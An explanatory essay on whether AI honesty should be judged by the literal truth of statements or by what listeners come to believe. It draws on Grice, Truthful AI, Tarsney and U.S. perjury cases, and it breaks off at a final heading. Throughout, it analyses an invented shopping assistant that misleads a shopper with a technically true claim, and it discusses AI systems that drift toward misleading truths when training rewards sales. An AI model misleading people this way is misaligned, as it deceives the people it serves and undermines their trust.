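# Judging AI Honesty by Literal Content or by What Listeners Come to Believe

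## What is said, what is implied and what the listener believes

An AI system is usually considered honest only if it does not tell people false things. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what more honesty requires, most sharply when everything a system states is true but its listeners (anyone who reads or hears its output) still come to believe something false. Some would judge such a system by the literal content of its statements, others by the beliefs its listeners form, and others by what a reasonable listener would foreseeably infer. The problem is much older than AI, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from the philosophy of language.

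In an invented case, a shopper asks an online shop's AI assistant whether a remedy relieves migraine. The assistant answers that it "has been clinically studied for migraine relief". This is true, but the only trial found no benefit. The answer raises the average shopper's credence that the remedy works (a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.30 to 0.65.

Someone judging the honesty of this exchange could look at the sentence, at any beliefs and intentions behind it, or at the belief the shopper leaves with. One of these can change while another stays the same. If the shopper were a neurologist who had read the trial, the same sentence would leave her belief unchanged. If a human clerk gave the answer after reading only the box and assuming that the study went well, the sentence and its effect would be the same, but the clerk would not have meant to deceive anyone. If the answer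 had simply been "it relieves migraine", which is false, the shopper's belief might still have ended up at about 0.65.

### From the words to the inference

The literal content of a statement is what its words mean in context. Context is needed because words alone are often incomplete or ambiguous. Most later work on implied meaning builds on *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), which gives the example "He is in the grip of a vice". A listener who knows English still needs to know who "he" is, what time the speaker has in mind, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool.

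How much context adds to what a speaker says is disputed. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, points out that people would readily take "I have not had breakfast" to be about that morning, but would not limit "I have not been unfaithful" in the same way. He adopts the philosopher Jennifer Saul's test, under which context adds to what someone said only where the sentence would otherwise fail to express anything true or false. A child who announces "I've finished" in a conversation about homework has said that he has finished his homework, because the sentence is incomplete without an object. "Has been clinically studied for migraine relief" is already complete, so on this test its literal content includes nothing about the result. Barber suspects that nobody can state a robust boundary between saying and merely meaning. That is a worry for any standard built on the boundary,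 although the migraine sentence does not look like a hard case.

A statement entails whatever has to be true if the statement is true. "The trial enrolled forty patients" entails that it enrolled more than thirty. The assistant's answer entails that at least one study took place, but not that the study went well. Chaffin (1979), in a psychological comparison of necessary and invited inferences, describes necessary inferences as depending on knowledge of language and invited ones as depending on knowledge about the world. The shopper can't tell how the trial came out from her knowledge of English alone, but her experience of shops, and of why people mention studies, suggests an answer.

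An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the listener works out by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. In Grice's example, a man standing by a stranded car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by implicates that the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, although he doesn't say so, because his reply would be irrelevant unless he thought this was possible.

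The assumption at work here is the Cooperative Principle: people in a conversation expect one another to contribute what its accepted purpose requires at that stage. Grice sorted the more specific expectations, which he called maxims, into four categories:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more (he was less sure of the second half).
- Quality: try to make the contribution true, which rules out saying what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
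- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding obscurity and ambiguity.

The shopper's inference closely fits Grice's account. She asked whether the remedy works, and the answer mentions a study without giving its result. A cooperative speaker who knew the result was bad would have told her, and one who thought the study was irrelevant to her question would not have mentioned it. She can therefore infer that the speaker thinks the study supports the remedy. The shopper need not go through these steps consciously. Grice accepted that people may grasp an implicature by intuition, as long as an argument of this kind could replace the intuition.

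The shopper reasons correctly, but from a mistaken assumption of cooperation. Grice lists violating a maxim "quietly and unostentatiously" as one way of failing to fulfil it, and he notes that a speaker who does so will sometimes be liable to mislead. He contrasts this with failing to fulfil a maxim blatantly, as when a tutor writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. The reader can see that something is missing and correctly infers that the tutor thinks the student is no good at philosophy. The migraine answer also leaves something out, but the shopper has no way of knowing that there was a bad result.

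Two other properties of implicatures matter for judging honesty. First, a speaker can usually cancel one without self-contradiction: "It has been clinically studied for migraine relief, and the only trial found no benefit" would be odd coming from a shop, but it is consistent. Second, implicatures are often indeterminate. When several different suppositions would each make a reply cooperative, Grice treats the implicature as an open-ended set of alternatives joined by "or". The shopper might conclude that the remedy works, that there is some decent evidence for it, merely that doctors take it seriously, or even that the assistant does not know how the trial came out. The last reading resembles one of Grice's own examples, in which someone asks where a friend lives, is told "Somewhere in the South of France", and can infer that the speaker does not know the town.

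A pragmatic implication is a claim that a sentence leads people to expect but neither states nor logically entails. "She dropped the wine glass on the stone floor" pragmatically implies that the glass broke. Memory researchers use the term when they study whether people later recall a phrase like "clinically studied" as something stronger. The definition depends only on what hearers expect, so a sentence can have a pragmatic implication even if nobody meant anything by it. Grice's definition of conversational implicature is more demanding because it requires the speaker to think that the listener can work out the implied claim. On a strict reading, then, an AI system with no such thoughts would implicate nothing, though its sentences would still have pragmatic implications. For most purposes it does little harm to speak of the answer's implicature anyway, because the shopper reasons the same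 way in either case.

### Lying, misleading and being mistaken

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In a short story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner still lied under the traditional definition. The listener also does not have to believe the statement for it to be a lie. Philosophers have challenged every part of this definition. Barber, for example, uses a simpler one, in which lying is saying something one knows to be untrue, whether or not one intends to deceive.

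*Truthfully Misleading* (Reboul, 2021) takes two differences between misleading and lying from Saul. First, "mislead" is a success term, so a speaker misleads someone only if that person ends up with a false belief. Second, a speaker can mislead unintentionally, whereas lying has to be deliberate. Some philosophers, including Barber, instead use "merely misleading" for an attempt to deceive without a literal falsehood, whether or not it succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* illustrates the contrast with lying in a short exchange. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." If she knows that she does not have to work, she is lying. If she does have to work but knows that she is also going to the party, she may be guilty of misleading Alan, but she has not lied to him.

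A speaker can also mislead someone unintentionally. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul concludes that the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that she misled him but did not deceive him, because they reserve "deceive" for intentional cases.

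A speaker is mistaken when she sincerely states something false. Someone who misreads a summary of the trial and tells a friend that it showed a benefit has probably misled her friend, but she has not lied.

Under these definitions the assistant's answer is not a lie, because nothing in the case suggests that the assistant believed the statement was false. It is not a mistake either, since the statement is true. It did mislead the shopper, if the remedy does not work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that some philosophers count a truthful statement as a lie when the speaker uses it to implicate something she believes to be false. But most of the argument over AI does not depend on the word "lie". True but misleading statements are a practical problem because they are easy to defend. Reboul observes that the speaker leaves part of the responsibility for the false content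 with the hearer. The speaker, including a shop answering a disappointed migraine sufferer, can say that the hearer misunderstood, that the statement was literally true, and that it said so little because the speaker knew no more.

### Three standards and their verdicts

In this report, a statement's uptake is the beliefs a listener forms from it. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the word more narrowly, to mean that the listener recognises what kind of speech act someone has performed, such as a warning.

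Under the literal-content standard, a statement passes unless its literal content is negligently false. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose a standard of this type in *Truthful AI*. They count a falsehood as negligent if the system could feasibly have recognised that it was unacceptably likely to be false. Their standard deliberately disregards how any particular listener reacts. The assistant's answer is true, so it passes. They would not call it admirable, since they also describe a broader ideal of truthfulness that rules out using true statements to mislead, but they regard that ideal as too vague to specify precisely.

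Under the listener-uptake standard, a statement passes if it does not move its listeners' beliefs in the wrong direction. If the remedy does nothing, the answer fails, because it lowered the average shopper's credence in the truth from 0.70 to 0.35. But one disappointing trial does not prove that a remedy is useless, since a small trial can miss a real effect. A more careful version of the standard would compare the shopper's belief with the one she would hold under semi-ideal conditions, having seen all the publicly available relevant information and had adequate time to think. The answer would very likely still fail, because it is hard to see how reading about a trial that found no benefit could have raised her credence that the remedy works from 0.30 to 0.65.

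Under the reasonable-listener standard, a statement passes unless the speaker should have foreseen that a reasonable listener would infer something false from it. The verdict here depends on whether the shopper's inference was foreseeable, which the case as described does not quite settle. She asked whether the remedy works, so a reply invites her to treat it as an answer to that question, and the rise in the average credence suggests that her reaction was ordinary. But a wary reader might notice that the answer leaves out the result, and infer only that the assistant did not know it. If reasonable shoppers are that wary, the shopper is more responsible for her false belief. The setting also matters, since the same words in a neutral catalogue of research would hardly suggest success to anyone. On balance the answer probably fails, but someone could accept this standard and still dispute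 that verdict.

### Why the speaker's intention does not settle it

Most people would want to know what a human salesman was trying to do. He deceived the shopper if he knew about the trial and chose his words to hide it, but he was careless at worst if he was repeating the label. The same question is harder to answer for the assistant because researchers dispute whether AI systems have intentions. Evans and colleagues expected that ascribing beliefs and goals to some more sophisticated systems would become useful, but they found it unclear how to do so for most systems of 2021. They also argued that the harm of a false claim does not depend on whether the system "believes" it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, acknowledges that its working definitions avoid the question of whether AI systems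 have intentions. It adds that the question still needs an answer, particularly for debates about who bears ethical and legal responsibility for harm.

Even if a system has intentions, it is hard to tell what they are. In the migraine answer, the model might have reproduced a phrase from the manufacturer's product page. Training might have rewarded answers that led to sales, as this phrase does, without anything inside the model representing the trial's result. Or the model might represent the result and produce a phrase that hides it from the shopper. The transcript is identical in each case. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing generative AI systems, rejects a definition of deception limited to deliberate falsehoods because an auditor cannot identify intent from a transcript. Its definition depends on whether the system conveys a commitment that conflicts with, or goes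 beyond, the facts and documents that the audit treats as ground truth.

Other definitions replace intention with something closer to function. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than seeking the truth. It notes that some people will object to including less strategic cases, such as sycophancy, because the system may not "know" that it is producing false beliefs. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), takes its formal definition from signalling theory, as biologists apply it to animal deception, and describes the false beliefs as securing outcomes that benefit the system. Under definitions like these, whether the shopping assistant was deceptive would depend on whether its training or instructions favoured making the sale, which the developer may know but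 the shopper does not.

Better tools for looking inside models would help only partly. The 2023 survey discusses "AI lie detectors" that would compare a system's outputs with its internal representation of the truth. In the migraine case, a detector that checked only the stated sentence would find no mismatch, because the sentence is true. The detector would also have to check the implied claim, and someone would first have to decide what that claim was.

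## The case for judging AI by what its statements literally say

To hold an AI system to what it implied, people have to decide what it implied, and two people reading the same transcript can disagree. The best-developed case for a literal-content standard starts from this difficulty. Evans and colleagues call a system narrowly truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods. A broadly truthful system avoids both lying and using true statements to mislead or misdirect people. It is also clear, informative, mostly cooperative in conversation, and open about the limits of its knowledge. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to be broadly truthful, and the shopping assistant that called a migraine remedy "clinically studied" plainly would not be. But they propose the narrow target for actual standards because they think people could specify and enforce it.

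Someone applying the narrow target would ignore both how any particular listener reacts to a statement and why the system made it. The system would almost never have to volunteer information, since it could always stay silent. Evans and colleagues present this target as a first step, and allow that more complex standards might later consider motives or harm.

### From falsehood to negligent falsehood

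They begin with three definitions, in which S stands for any statement, ∀ means "for every" and ⇒ means "if the first, then the second":

- Truthful: ∀S (the system states S ⇒ S is true)
- Honest: ∀S (the system states S ⇒ the system believes S)
- Undeluded: ∀S (the system believes S ⇒ S is true)

An honest system with no false beliefs must be truthful, since it states only what it believes. The reverse doesn't strictly follow, because a speaker can say something true without believing it. Sartre's prisoner did this when he tried to lie about his comrade's hiding place and accidentally told the truth. But a system would need extraordinary luck to do this consistently, so Evans and colleagues say that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest.

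"Honest" means much less here than in ordinary speech, and none of the definitions refers to a listener. If the shopping assistant believes a study took place, its answer about the remedy is honest as well as truthful. A system that has no beliefs and never says anything also satisfies all three definitions, so developers have to aim for systems that will state a truth when asked.

Evans and colleagues considered making honesty, in this thin sense, the main standard, and decided against it. Nobody has a reliable way to tell what an arbitrary AI system believes, and a developer who wanted to cheat could build one that is hard to interpret. Also, if training rewards a system for a false statement and penalises it for contradicting its own beliefs, the system can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe the statement. A sales system that sincerely overrated every product would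 pass an honesty check, but an evaluator checking its truthfulness would compare its claims with the products.

The rule "state no falsehoods" still needs amending before anyone could apply it. Checkers do not always know what is false, so they can penalise at most a *suspected falsehood*, a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false. The threshold depends on the setting and on how confident the statement sounded, and Evans and colleagues expect it to change as AI improves. They allow that a statement with a better than even chance of being true could be unacceptable if it suggested much more confidence than was justified.

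The system making the statement cannot always detect what is false either, so the standard penalises only *negligent* falsehoods, those that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as false. An evaluator would consider what information the system had, how well AI systems of the time handle the topic, and what standard of evidence the subject calls for. The evaluator would not excuse a system for being worse than its contemporaries, because an unscrupulous company could then escape blame by deploying a weak one.

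One test for negligence compares the system with others. In an example from Evans and colleagues, an AI system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. The claim was negligent if almost every other sales system would say something much closer to the truth about the same hats, or admit that it didn't know. This test fails if every system in the trade has the same incentive to exaggerate. The other method from Evans and colleagues scores a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. Evaluators with access to everything now known give one score, and a group of benchmark AI systems, trained to approximate such scores, gives another. The statement is a negligent falsehood if both scores are below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the evaluators give the hat claim 0.1. The claim was negligent if the benchmark systems give it 0.2,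 but false without being negligent if they give it 0.8 because the manufacturer had published a faked laboratory report that nobody had yet exposed.

### Why stop at the stated claim

A developer can build a system to comply with a rule only if she can tell in advance what would break it. Evans and colleagues object to the broad target mainly because developers would not know what people expected of them, outsiders would struggle to recognise violations, and it would be hard to set up transparent and fair institutions to enforce it. For example, to meet a requirement to be informative, the shopping assistant could have mentioned the trial's result, its size, the existence of better-tested remedies, and the case for seeing a doctor, but there is no obvious point at which it would have said enough. In contrast, evaluators can determine whether the evidence supports the sentence "it relieves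 migraine", although this may take some work.

The negligence condition gives the developer fair notice in a second way. Before release, she can test whether her system states things that current AI could recognise as probably false, but she has no comparable way to test what every future customer will conclude from a true sentence.

A literal-content standard also doesn't require anyone to establish the speaker's intentions, which are hard to ascribe to AI systems, or the effects on listeners, which are hard to measure. Evans and colleagues considered a standard against damaging falsehoods and rejected it as difficult and expensive to apply, because an evaluator would have to trace causes and effects well beyond the statement. It would also miss people who were harmed only indirectly or who never realised that they had been deceived. The invented migraine case stipulates how far the average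 shopper's credence rose, but a real shop keeps no such record. Effects are even harder to establish with conversational AI, because a system can tell falsehoods to the people who know least about a topic while telling experts the truth, so that nobody in a position to object hears the falsehood. Under a literal-content standard, a single saved transcript could show the violation even if nobody can find the listener.

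A demanding rule against falsehood is feasible because a system that is unsure can always decline to answer or say that it is unsure. Evans and colleagues even see a strong case for letting a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. They favor this latitude partly because they worry that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship or propaganda. A body that ruled on what statements suggest, as well as on what they literally say, would have far more discretion, and political interests would have more reason to capture it.

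However, a rule that almost never requires a system to disclose anything cannot count it as dishonest when the assistant in the migraine case leaves out the trial's result. A shopping assistant that quotes good results and omits bad ones will mislead any customer who has not noticed the pattern.

Evans and colleagues accept that a literal standard will miss some misleading statements because they expect a significant fraction of the harm to come from severe falsehoods, which any well-informed person would judge obviously far from the truth. They note that if a system were scored by its average accuracy, many half-truths could outweigh one clear lie. They suggest scoring each claim's falsity as (1 − accuracy)^*a*, where a larger *a* gives more weight to the worst statements. With *a* = 1, ten slightly inaccurate claims, each with an accuracy of 0.9, count for as much as one flat falsehood,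 but with *a* = 3 the ten together count for only a hundredth as much as the falsehood.

### Asking whether the last answer was misleading

Their other reason for accepting the narrow target is that a listener may be able to use a system's narrow truthfulness to find out whether it has misled her. They call this *truthfulness amplification*. She asks a follow-up question about the conversation, such as whether a well-informed outsider would say that the system had misled her. A system that avoids negligent falsehoods cannot answer no if the true answer is clearly yes.

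In the migraine case, the shopper could ask whether she would significantly change her mind if she spent a day researching the remedy. The assistant would have to say yes, admit that it did not know, or refuse to answer. Evans and colleagues hope that most systems would answer because refusing would look suspicious. She could also undo the deception with one ordinary question, by asking whether the trial found a benefit.

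Evans and colleagues prefer follow-up questions whose answers outsiders can verify. If a user asks "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?", an evaluator can check the answer only by looking inside the system or relying on indirect evidence. They instead imagine an independent firm, the "AI Auditors", with a long public record of judging whether conversations were misleading. A user could ask whether the AI Auditors would judge that the system had misled her in the last three minutes. If the firm's past verdicts are consistent enough, one answer is true and the other is a negligent falsehood. "Misleading" is still a vague term, but the question is now a factual one about what a particular firm would decide.

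Users could also ask follow-up questions to catch honest mistakes. If a system got one question in ten wrong and its errors were independent, three answers about the same point would all be wrong only once in a thousand times. Real errors are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller.

Evans and colleagues suggest that, before a system's release, evaluators could use an automated questioner to find topics on which the system states a falsehood and then press it with related questions. No current method can guarantee that a system never makes a mistake, but they think evaluators might be able to demand that it never lies to defend a mistake.

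### Literal truth before the U.S. Supreme Court

American courts have had to decide whether someone can break a law against false statements by saying something true. The leading perjury case is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston owned a film company that had sought an arrangement with its creditors, and a lawyer for one of them questioned him under oath about his assets. The lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and Bronston said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had, and Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." Both answers were true, but Bronston had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had drawn checks on it worth more than $180,000.

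A jury convicted him of perjury, and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion started with the statute, which applies to a witness who wilfully states something "which he does not believe to be true". Bronston had implied something he did not believe, which the statute does not make a crime. Burger accepted that in casual conversation a listener might reasonably take the answer as a denial. He explained in a footnote that competent witnesses do not usually give irrelevant answers, so the questioner may suppose that the reply means no. Grice published very similar reasoning about relevance two years later.

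Burger put the burden on the questioner to "pin the witness down". He thought a lawyer who notices that an answer doesn't fit the question should ask another, and that one more question would have been enough here. He also worried that juries would otherwise have to guess whether an unresponsive answer was meant to mislead, and that witnesses might be afraid to testify if a jury could hold them responsible for an examiner's misunderstanding.

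More than fifty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a different statute in a similar way in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, the first for $110,000. After the bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) became responsible for collecting the debt. Its loan servicer sent Thompson an invoice for about $269,000, including interest. He called and said that he had "no idea where the 269 number comes from" and that he thought he had borrowed $110,000. He later said something similar to two FDIC contractors. Prosecutors charged him under a law against knowingly making "any false statement" to influence the FDIC's action on a loan. Thompson argued that he had borrowed $110,000, even though he later borrowed more. The lower courts said they did not need to consider this argument because they thought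 the law also covered misleading statements.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. "False" means "not true", some misleading statements are true, and Congress had written "false or misleading" in many other statutes when it wanted to cover both. The opinion uses an example from oral argument in which a doctor tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died. The doctor may have said something true, but the patient will probably think that the operations went well. The Court did not decide whether Thompson's own statements were false. It sent that question back to the appeals court and agreed with both sides that at least some context is relevant. Thompson had conceded that his statement would have been false as a reply to "did you borrow $269,000?". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the appeals court had little left to do because the jury had already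 found the statements false, according to The Hill's *Supreme Court sides with ex-Chicago alderperson in corruption conviction appeal*.

These cases support a literal-content standard up to a point. The judges were well aware of what the statements implied but had reasons to rule only on their literal content. Two of those reasons apply fairly directly to AI: people need to know in advance what will get them punished, and it is hazardous to let a tribunal speculate about what someone meant to convey. But neither court treated literal truth as honesty. Burger thought Bronston's answers might well have been "shrewdly calculated to evade". In both cases the justices were interpreting a criminal statute, and legislatures can word statutes differently.

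Burger's reasoning also depends on the setting. In another footnote he distinguished perjury from fraud, where the law does punish people for creating false impressions with literally true statements. He quoted the drafters of a model criminal code, who explained that in fraud the speaker generally chooses and arranges what to say, whereas in court the lawyers and the judge largely control how much a witness discloses. A shop's AI assistant looks more like the speaker in a fraud case. It decides what to tell the shopper about the trial, and although she can ask questions, she is not a trained examiner with a file of bank records.

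### Drift towards misleading truths

If developers penalise a system for stating falsehoods but still reward it for making sales, it may learn to make them with misleading truths. Davis made this argument about people, before the proposal for AI truthfulness standards, in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*. He was criticising a code of personal honesty described by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, under which one never says anything literally false. Yudkowsky had suggested that asking of every sentence "Is this statement actually and literally true?" helps people out of a fog of half-truths. Davis suspects that under enough pressure it does the opposite. He compares it to a problem in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers want. If designers forbid one bad way of achieving a goal, the system tends to move to the "nearest unblocked"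 strategy, which is probably also bad. For example, a system that is trying to make people happy and may not give them heroin will give them cocaine. Likewise, a person who wants to deceive but refuses to lie will get better at selective reporting, false implicatures and clever equivocation, and may feel honest throughout.

Davis illustrates this with an episode from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government institute damages the reputation of a new alloy without saying anything false about it. He imagines the scientist who drafted the statement, whose boss wants the alloy to look bad even though every test has shown it to be better than steel. The scientist writes that a crack might possibly appear after heavy use, checks that this is literally true, and goes on to the next sentence.

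One reply is that people are still better off if those who want to deceive them can use only true statements. Davis concedes that enemies can do less harm by selecting truths than by making things up. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, wants a stricter standard than Evans and colleagues do, but he similarly concedes that it is much easier to swindle people out of their life savings with outright falsehoods than with the selected truths of ordinary marketing. So even if every system drifted as far as it could toward misleading people with true statements, a ban on false statements might still have prevented the worst frauds.

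That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that listeners stay equally wary and systems equally skilled. Customers who learn that an assistant never states a falsehood may become less careful about what it suggests. Davis has this worry about his fictional institute, which the public trusts because it claims to speak for science. Evans and colleagues expect AI to become better at misleading people without violating any fixed norm, so they propose making the norms more demanding over time. This would help with vague, exaggerated or overconfident claims, but not with a true sentence such as "it has been clinically studied for migraine relief", which would pass at any accuracy threshold. To rule out that sentence, a stricter standard would have to cover implied claims, which would bring back the vagueness that led Evans and colleagues to choose a narrow target.

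A better reply is that Davis's mechanism needs something that rewards deception, and evaluators could look for that directly. Evans and colleagues suggest that certification might include checking whether a system's training could have encouraged it to lie. Evaluators could also check whether training rewarded sales, clicks or approval regardless of what customers came to believe. This would usefully supplement a literal-content standard, but it would judge how a company trained its system rather than what the system said. How strong the drift would be is an empirical question, and Davis offers only an analogy and, as he admits, fictional evidence.

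### How much of the context counts as literal

The next objection is that a statement's words do not fix its literal content. Davis points out that fluent speakers constantly use metaphors without noticing them. Nobody would accuse a study group's leader of lying when she says "Look how far we've come today!" to people who have not left the room. He concludes that asking whether a statement is literally true can mean asking whether it is "true as the audience will interpret it", which is hard to establish, or "true on some interpretation that the words permit", which is easy to satisfy. Under the easier test, a speaker can defend a statement by choosing whichever reading is true.

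Evans and colleagues consider how to score ambiguous statements such as "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true of its height but not of its volume. Their evaluators would score each reading separately and weight it by how likely a listener would be to read the sentence that way. If nine in ten listeners would think of height, the sentence scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Evaluators can still disregard any particular listener, because the weights are averages and concern how people read the words, not what they go on to believe. But this method makes the score depend partly on listeners, when the standard was supposed to be about the statement.

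Evans and colleagues would be prepared to treat the sentence "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" as negligent, because economists reasonably disagree about it and the flat wording suggests otherwise. They would pass a version that mentioned the disagreement. The original sentence contains no claim about how sure the speaker is, so their standard penalises unwarranted confidence that a sentence conveys without stating. It would therefore be inaccurate to say that they care only about literal content. They can fairly reply that the signals of confidence are conventional enough for an evaluator to recognise them in a transcript, but a critic can still reasonably ask why this kind of suggestion counts when the others do not.

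The courts also consider some context. The trial judge in Bronston's case had imagined someone who entered a store fifty times in a day and, when asked how often, said five. Burger doubted that this was even "technically true", because one has to judge an answer by the question it purports to answer. He thought Bronston's reply was different because it did not answer the question, so one could test it only by speculating about what it implied. On this approach, a small word can change whether a reply counts as false. Asked whether the remedy relieves migraine, the assistant said neither yes nor no, only that it "has been clinically studied for migraine relief". Had it said "Yes, it has been clinically studied for migraine relief", the "yes" would most naturally have answered her question, and the evidence does not support that answer. A developer could train a system to drop the "yes" without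 making its answers any less misleading.

The obvious way to limit the effect of context on the literal standard is to separate what a listener takes the words to mean from what she infers from the fact that someone said them. The shopper does not think that "studied" means "shown to work", but she infers that a shop would hardly mention a study that had failed. Only doubt about what the words mean is ambiguity, and only ambiguity should affect the weights. This distinction is principled and covers a great many cases, but the measure that Evans and colleagues suggest in a footnote might not respect it. They would weight an interpretation by how confidently listeners would expect the system, if asked to clarify, to say that it had intended that interpretation. Many shoppers might expect the assistant to explain that it meant the studies were encouraging. If that reading received a weight of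 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.1, and the plain reading received a weight of 0.6 and an accuracy of 1, the answer would score 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. Whether it passed would depend on a threshold that nobody chose with implicatures in mind. Barber's suspicion that there is no robust boundary between saying and merely meaning therefore has some practical force here, even though the migraine sentence looked like an easy case.

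Literal content can still serve as a basis for rules, because most false statements about prices, dates, drug doses and trial results are false on any reading an ordinary speaker would consider. But defenders of the standard can no longer claim that it requires no judgement about listeners.

### Listeners who cannot ask, or do not know to

The defence of the narrow target relies heavily on amplification, which is supposed to catch misleading statements that a ban on falsehoods would allow. Tarsney calls amplification a useful idea but doubts that it makes truthfulness a reliable safeguard, and he notes that Evans and colleagues do not claim that it does. People who receive marketing and political messages often cannot ask a follow-up question, and those who can may not think to. A sufficiently capable system might also discourage the right questions by building unwarranted trust, or give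 answers that were themselves misleading but not negligently false.

The shopper would not think to ask for more, because nothing in the assistant's answer alerts her. A customer who already suspected that the trial had failed would hardly need more detail. Burger could expect a lawyer to notice an evasive answer because that is part of a lawyer's job, but he still had to concede that Bronston's questioner may have been misled.

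Other people or machines could ask the questions. Evans and colleagues imagine personal AI assistants that flag or filter messages from uncertified systems, and platforms that mark a post as possibly false when a truthful AI system disputes it. Automated questioning before release would protect customers who never ask anything. Since many people use the same shopping assistant, one suspicious customer who asked about the trial and published the reply could warn the rest. These measures should work best when many people see the same message, and less well when a system tailors its wording to each person. In that case, the published reply may concern a sentence that nobody else received, and the test conversations may not resemble the real ones.

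Misleading replies to the follow-up question are easier to limit. If an assistant responds to "Would the AI Auditors say that you misled me?" with a true remark about its excellent ratings, it has not answered the question, and the user, or a program acting for her, can insist on a yes or a no. A shop could even run the question automatically after every answer and show the customer the result, which would remove the burden from the listener. But the protection would then come from the auditors' verdicts, and the auditors would need an account of what makes a true statement misleading. Tarsney thinks that such an account should consider how a statement affects its listeners' beliefs.

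## The case for judging AI by what listeners come to believe

Tarsney defines a statement as deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs about that question further from the beliefs she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The statement can be anything from one sentence to a long reply. Tarsney defines manipulation similarly, with choices in place of beliefs.

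Under these conditions the listener has seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think, but Tarsney does not assume that she reasons well or reaches the right conclusion. He keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could put real people in them, or at least close to them, and find out what they believe.

Tarsney uses "endorse" to mean that the listener, looking at her actual situation from the better-informed one, would consider the belief rational or otherwise appropriate. He takes the idea from ethical theories on which a person ought to do what a better-informed version of herself would advise. The definition could cause trouble if "appropriate" only meant "excusable". A shopper who had since read about the failed migraine trial might then endorse her earlier trust in the remedy, because it was reasonable given only what the shop's assistant had told her.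 But Tarsney says that the beliefs a listener would endorse will usually be the ones she would form under semi-ideal conditions, and the definition works best when read that way.

### What Tarsney wanted from a definition

One of Tarsney's three requirements was that the definition cover more than false statements, because true statements can also deceive people in many ways. A politician can say that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under a plan that raises everyone's, which implies that others won't pay more. A news channel can report crime after crime by members of one group without ever claiming that the group is unusually criminal. The channel can mislead its audience even if no single report implies anything false, so an evaluator who checked each report separately, for implied claims as well as stated ones, might find nothing wrong.

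Tests of AI systems rarely look for this kind of deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading output from language models. All 50 tested for fabricated content and nine tested for omissions, but only three touched on technically true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implicature.

Tarsney also wants a definition that attributes no mental states to the AI system. He points out that it is difficult to know what a system believes or intends, and that the people using it may not intend to deceive anyone either. A political campaign could send voters individual messages written by a language model, some of them misleading, without anyone on its staff knowing. He is mainly worried about effects, and a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever its mental states. He grants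 that a system with a real intention to deceive might mislead people in a wider range of situations, so its mental states could still help predict what it will do.

Tarsney also wanted to avoid paternalism. If AI were judged by whether it led people to justified beliefs, a system could pass by deceiving them for their own good. For example, it might hide evidence of vaccine side effects so that people correctly concluded that vaccines are generally safe. Someone would also have to decide which beliefs are justified, and he expects that in practice this would mean promoting the beliefs of developers or regulators. He therefore uses the listener's own informed judgement as the benchmark.

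### Why AI might need a stricter standard than people

People tolerate a good deal of mild deception from one another. A lawyer says he is confident the jury will acquit, whatever he really thinks. A carmaker advertises its safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. Tarsney thinks people can live with this because they expect and adjust for it, and because speakers are not usually so much cleverer than their listeners that they can take great advantage of them.

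Tarsney doubts that this will hold for AI. A language model can write a different message for each of millions of people, or pose as a crowd of strangers who all agree. Competing persuaders might not cancel out, since one party could gain an electoral advantage by getting the best system a few months early. Future systems may also become good enough at persuasion to mislead people without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty. And people may come to trust them too much. Tarsney says he follows his navigation app so blindly that it could easily send him past particular billboards, and he expects people to rely on AI assistants in the same way for many other tasks.

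He draws on Evans and colleagues to argue that it would be reasonable to demand more of AI. They suggested that AI systems could plausibly meet higher standards more consistently than people, that a machine's right to lie matters less than a person's, and that machines could be much cheaper to monitor.

Much of this was a forecast when Tarsney made it in early 2024. The argument applies very well to mass marketing and political messages. It is weaker for a single shop's AI assistant, which reaches fewer people, although the same underlying model may be answering customers in thousands of other shops.

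### The migraine answer in numbers

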